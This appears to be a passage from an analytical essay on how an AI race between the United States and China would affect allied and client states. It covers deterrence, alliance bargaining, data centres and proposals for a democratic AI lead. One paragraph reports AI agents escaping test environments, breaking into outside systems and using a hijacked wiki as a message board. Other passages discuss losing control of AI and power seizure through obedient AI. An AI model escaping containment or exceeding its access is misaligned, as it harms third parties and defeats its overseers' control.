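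Nuclear deterrence would protect Russia and China far better than it would protect client states. Poland, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, partly because the United States stopped some of its allies from getting them. A state that led in AI but could never disarm China might still be able to dictate terms to countries that had relied on it for defense.

Rivals might act before it is clear whether AI would give one state dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state about to be overtaken would sabotage the leader's AI projects, first by cyberattack and then perhaps by bombing data centres, and that fear of this would deter states from racing for dominance. Such deterrence requires each side to know how advanced the other's AI is. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so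 two governments could enter a crisis each believing that it would win. A mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a war as easily as a correct one. Any ally that hosted American data centres could also become a target, which would be a new form of entrapment.

Cheap weapons might let weaker opponents erode a leading state's advantage. The American analyst Scharre (2026) argues that the US military's technological dominance is waning because drones and AI are available to almost everyone, and that the US began to experience this in the war with Iran. His evidence comes from a real war, but one fought with today's drones, so it is weak evidence about AI systems that do not exist yet.

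A lead in AI already matters in cyber operations, and researchers can measure it there, as in the tests of Kimi K3 against American models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its strongest model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Allied governments run the same software. Whoever learns of such a flaw first can have it repaired, which helps everyone, or can keep it secret and use it to spy on allies as well as enemies. Parrack thinks that a ninefold lead in compute would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. The US government would decide whether some of those defenders protected allies such as Poland or South Korea.

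### If the leader needs its allies less

A protector also gets something from its clients, such as bases, skilled workers, customers and votes. Suppose ending the relationship would cost a client 10% of its income and its protector 1%. If AI could replace most of what the client supplies, the protector's loss might fall to 0.1%. The client would be no more dependent than before, but the protector would lose only a tenth as much by carrying out a threat to end the relationship. Small allies would find it much harder to bargain in the ways Keohane described.

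Nobody has measured this effect or modelled it in any detail. Its plausibility varies with what the ally supplies:

- **Labour.** Foreign office work is probably the most exposed. India earns roughly $200 billion a year from exports of software and related services, and programming is among the things that AI does best.
- **Expertise.** AI may help a country to reinvent what its allies know, but this takes time. Forethought notes that the United States would have to rediscover everything that ASML has learned before it could make advanced chips alone, and that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third everywhere. It thinks a gradual separation more likely.
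- **Bases.** Long-range unmanned weapons could make some of them unnecessary. Yet in the Gulf War, the example that Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do, the coalition spent months gathering its forces in Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 the United States negotiated for more sites in Greenland.
- **Markets.** American AI companies still earn a lot abroad, and Washington's order of June 2026 cost them sales. Schwab and colleagues point out that countries with no frontier developer cannot regulate how a model is made, only how companies sell and use it, so their influence lasts as long as their customers matter.

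So far AI has made some allies more valuable to the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control parts of the supply chain that it cannot replace soon. The United States may also need to build data centres abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the profits of AI data centres in different countries and found that speed matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. The United States ranks near the top with the United Arab Emirates, but if its projects took a year longer it would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. They conclude that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

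The paper urges democracies to work together, and the case for that is stronger if a coalition needs all its members. But Washington's compromise with the Dutch over chip tools supports the paper's argument. If AI does reduce the need for allies, it will probably first divide those with something scarce to offer from those that supplied labour or loyalty.

### Whether a democratic lead would protect others

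In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits.

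Anthropic has since described two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and keeps its lead in compute, and Anthropic expects democracies to set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States leaves loopholes in the controls, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic would profit from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but that does not make the fear of an authoritarian lead unreasonable. A government that censors its own citizens would gain new ways to censor people abroad if their countries relied on its models.

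Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the first country to win a race to build AI smarter than people would lose power along with everyone else, because nobody knows how to control such a system. He wanted governments to set safety standards and encourage powerful but controllable tools instead.

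The argument has changed since 2024 because AI systems have escaped their developers' control in minor ways. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into an Australian government health-statistics portal and took over a German software wiki, which they used as a message board. Australia and Germany are American allies, but neither had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The damage was small, but the incidents show that countries outside the AI race bear some of its risks.

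*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori et al., 2025) examines what an AI race between superpowers would mean for middle powers. It assumes that AI can give one state overwhelming superiority and that the superpowers do not agree to limit it. Under these assumptions, the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a losing superpower attacks before it is too late, or humans lose control of AI. Middle powers come out safely only if their preferred superpower wins without a major war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects their sovereignty although nothing forces it to. Even if each of these conditions were 80% likely, all three would be met only about half the time.

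The paper does not estimate how likely its assumptions are. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. Readers who doubt, for Fearon's reasons, that a decisive advantage is possible can reject the conclusion. But Amodei and Aschenbrenner cannot easily do so, because their own plans rely on a lead large enough to make rivals give up.

Their disagreement with the critics has narrowed in one respect. In 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for companies to deliberately slow development of the strongest models. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government in July to prepare for this through international agreements, according to the think tank IFP. Parrack argues that the United States can accept a slowdown because its real advantage is in chips, which it would keep. Rendall and colleagues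 add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

For client states, the most important of Amadori's conditions is the last, whether the winner would respect their sovereignty. Democracy in the winning country is only a partial safeguard. During the Cold War the United States replaced governments among its own allies, and the export order of June 2026 treated Britain like China. On the other hand, in 1956 the United States forced its friends Britain, France and Israel out of Egypt, which was not its ally. In all these cases the country had rivals and needed partners. Its democracy might also not survive a victory in AI. Forethought warns that a small group with obedient AI systems could seize power in the leading country, because the group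 would no longer need officials and soldiers to cooperate.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, which would make a hegemon's promises of restraint more reliable, but nobody has shown how this would work. Governments could already act on MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendation to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across many democratic countries and keep access to frontier AI open to many parties. Allies would then hold something the leader needed and would not have to rely on its goodwill. The United States would have to agree to this while it is ahead, and so far it has refused even to guarantee the EU's access to its chips and models.
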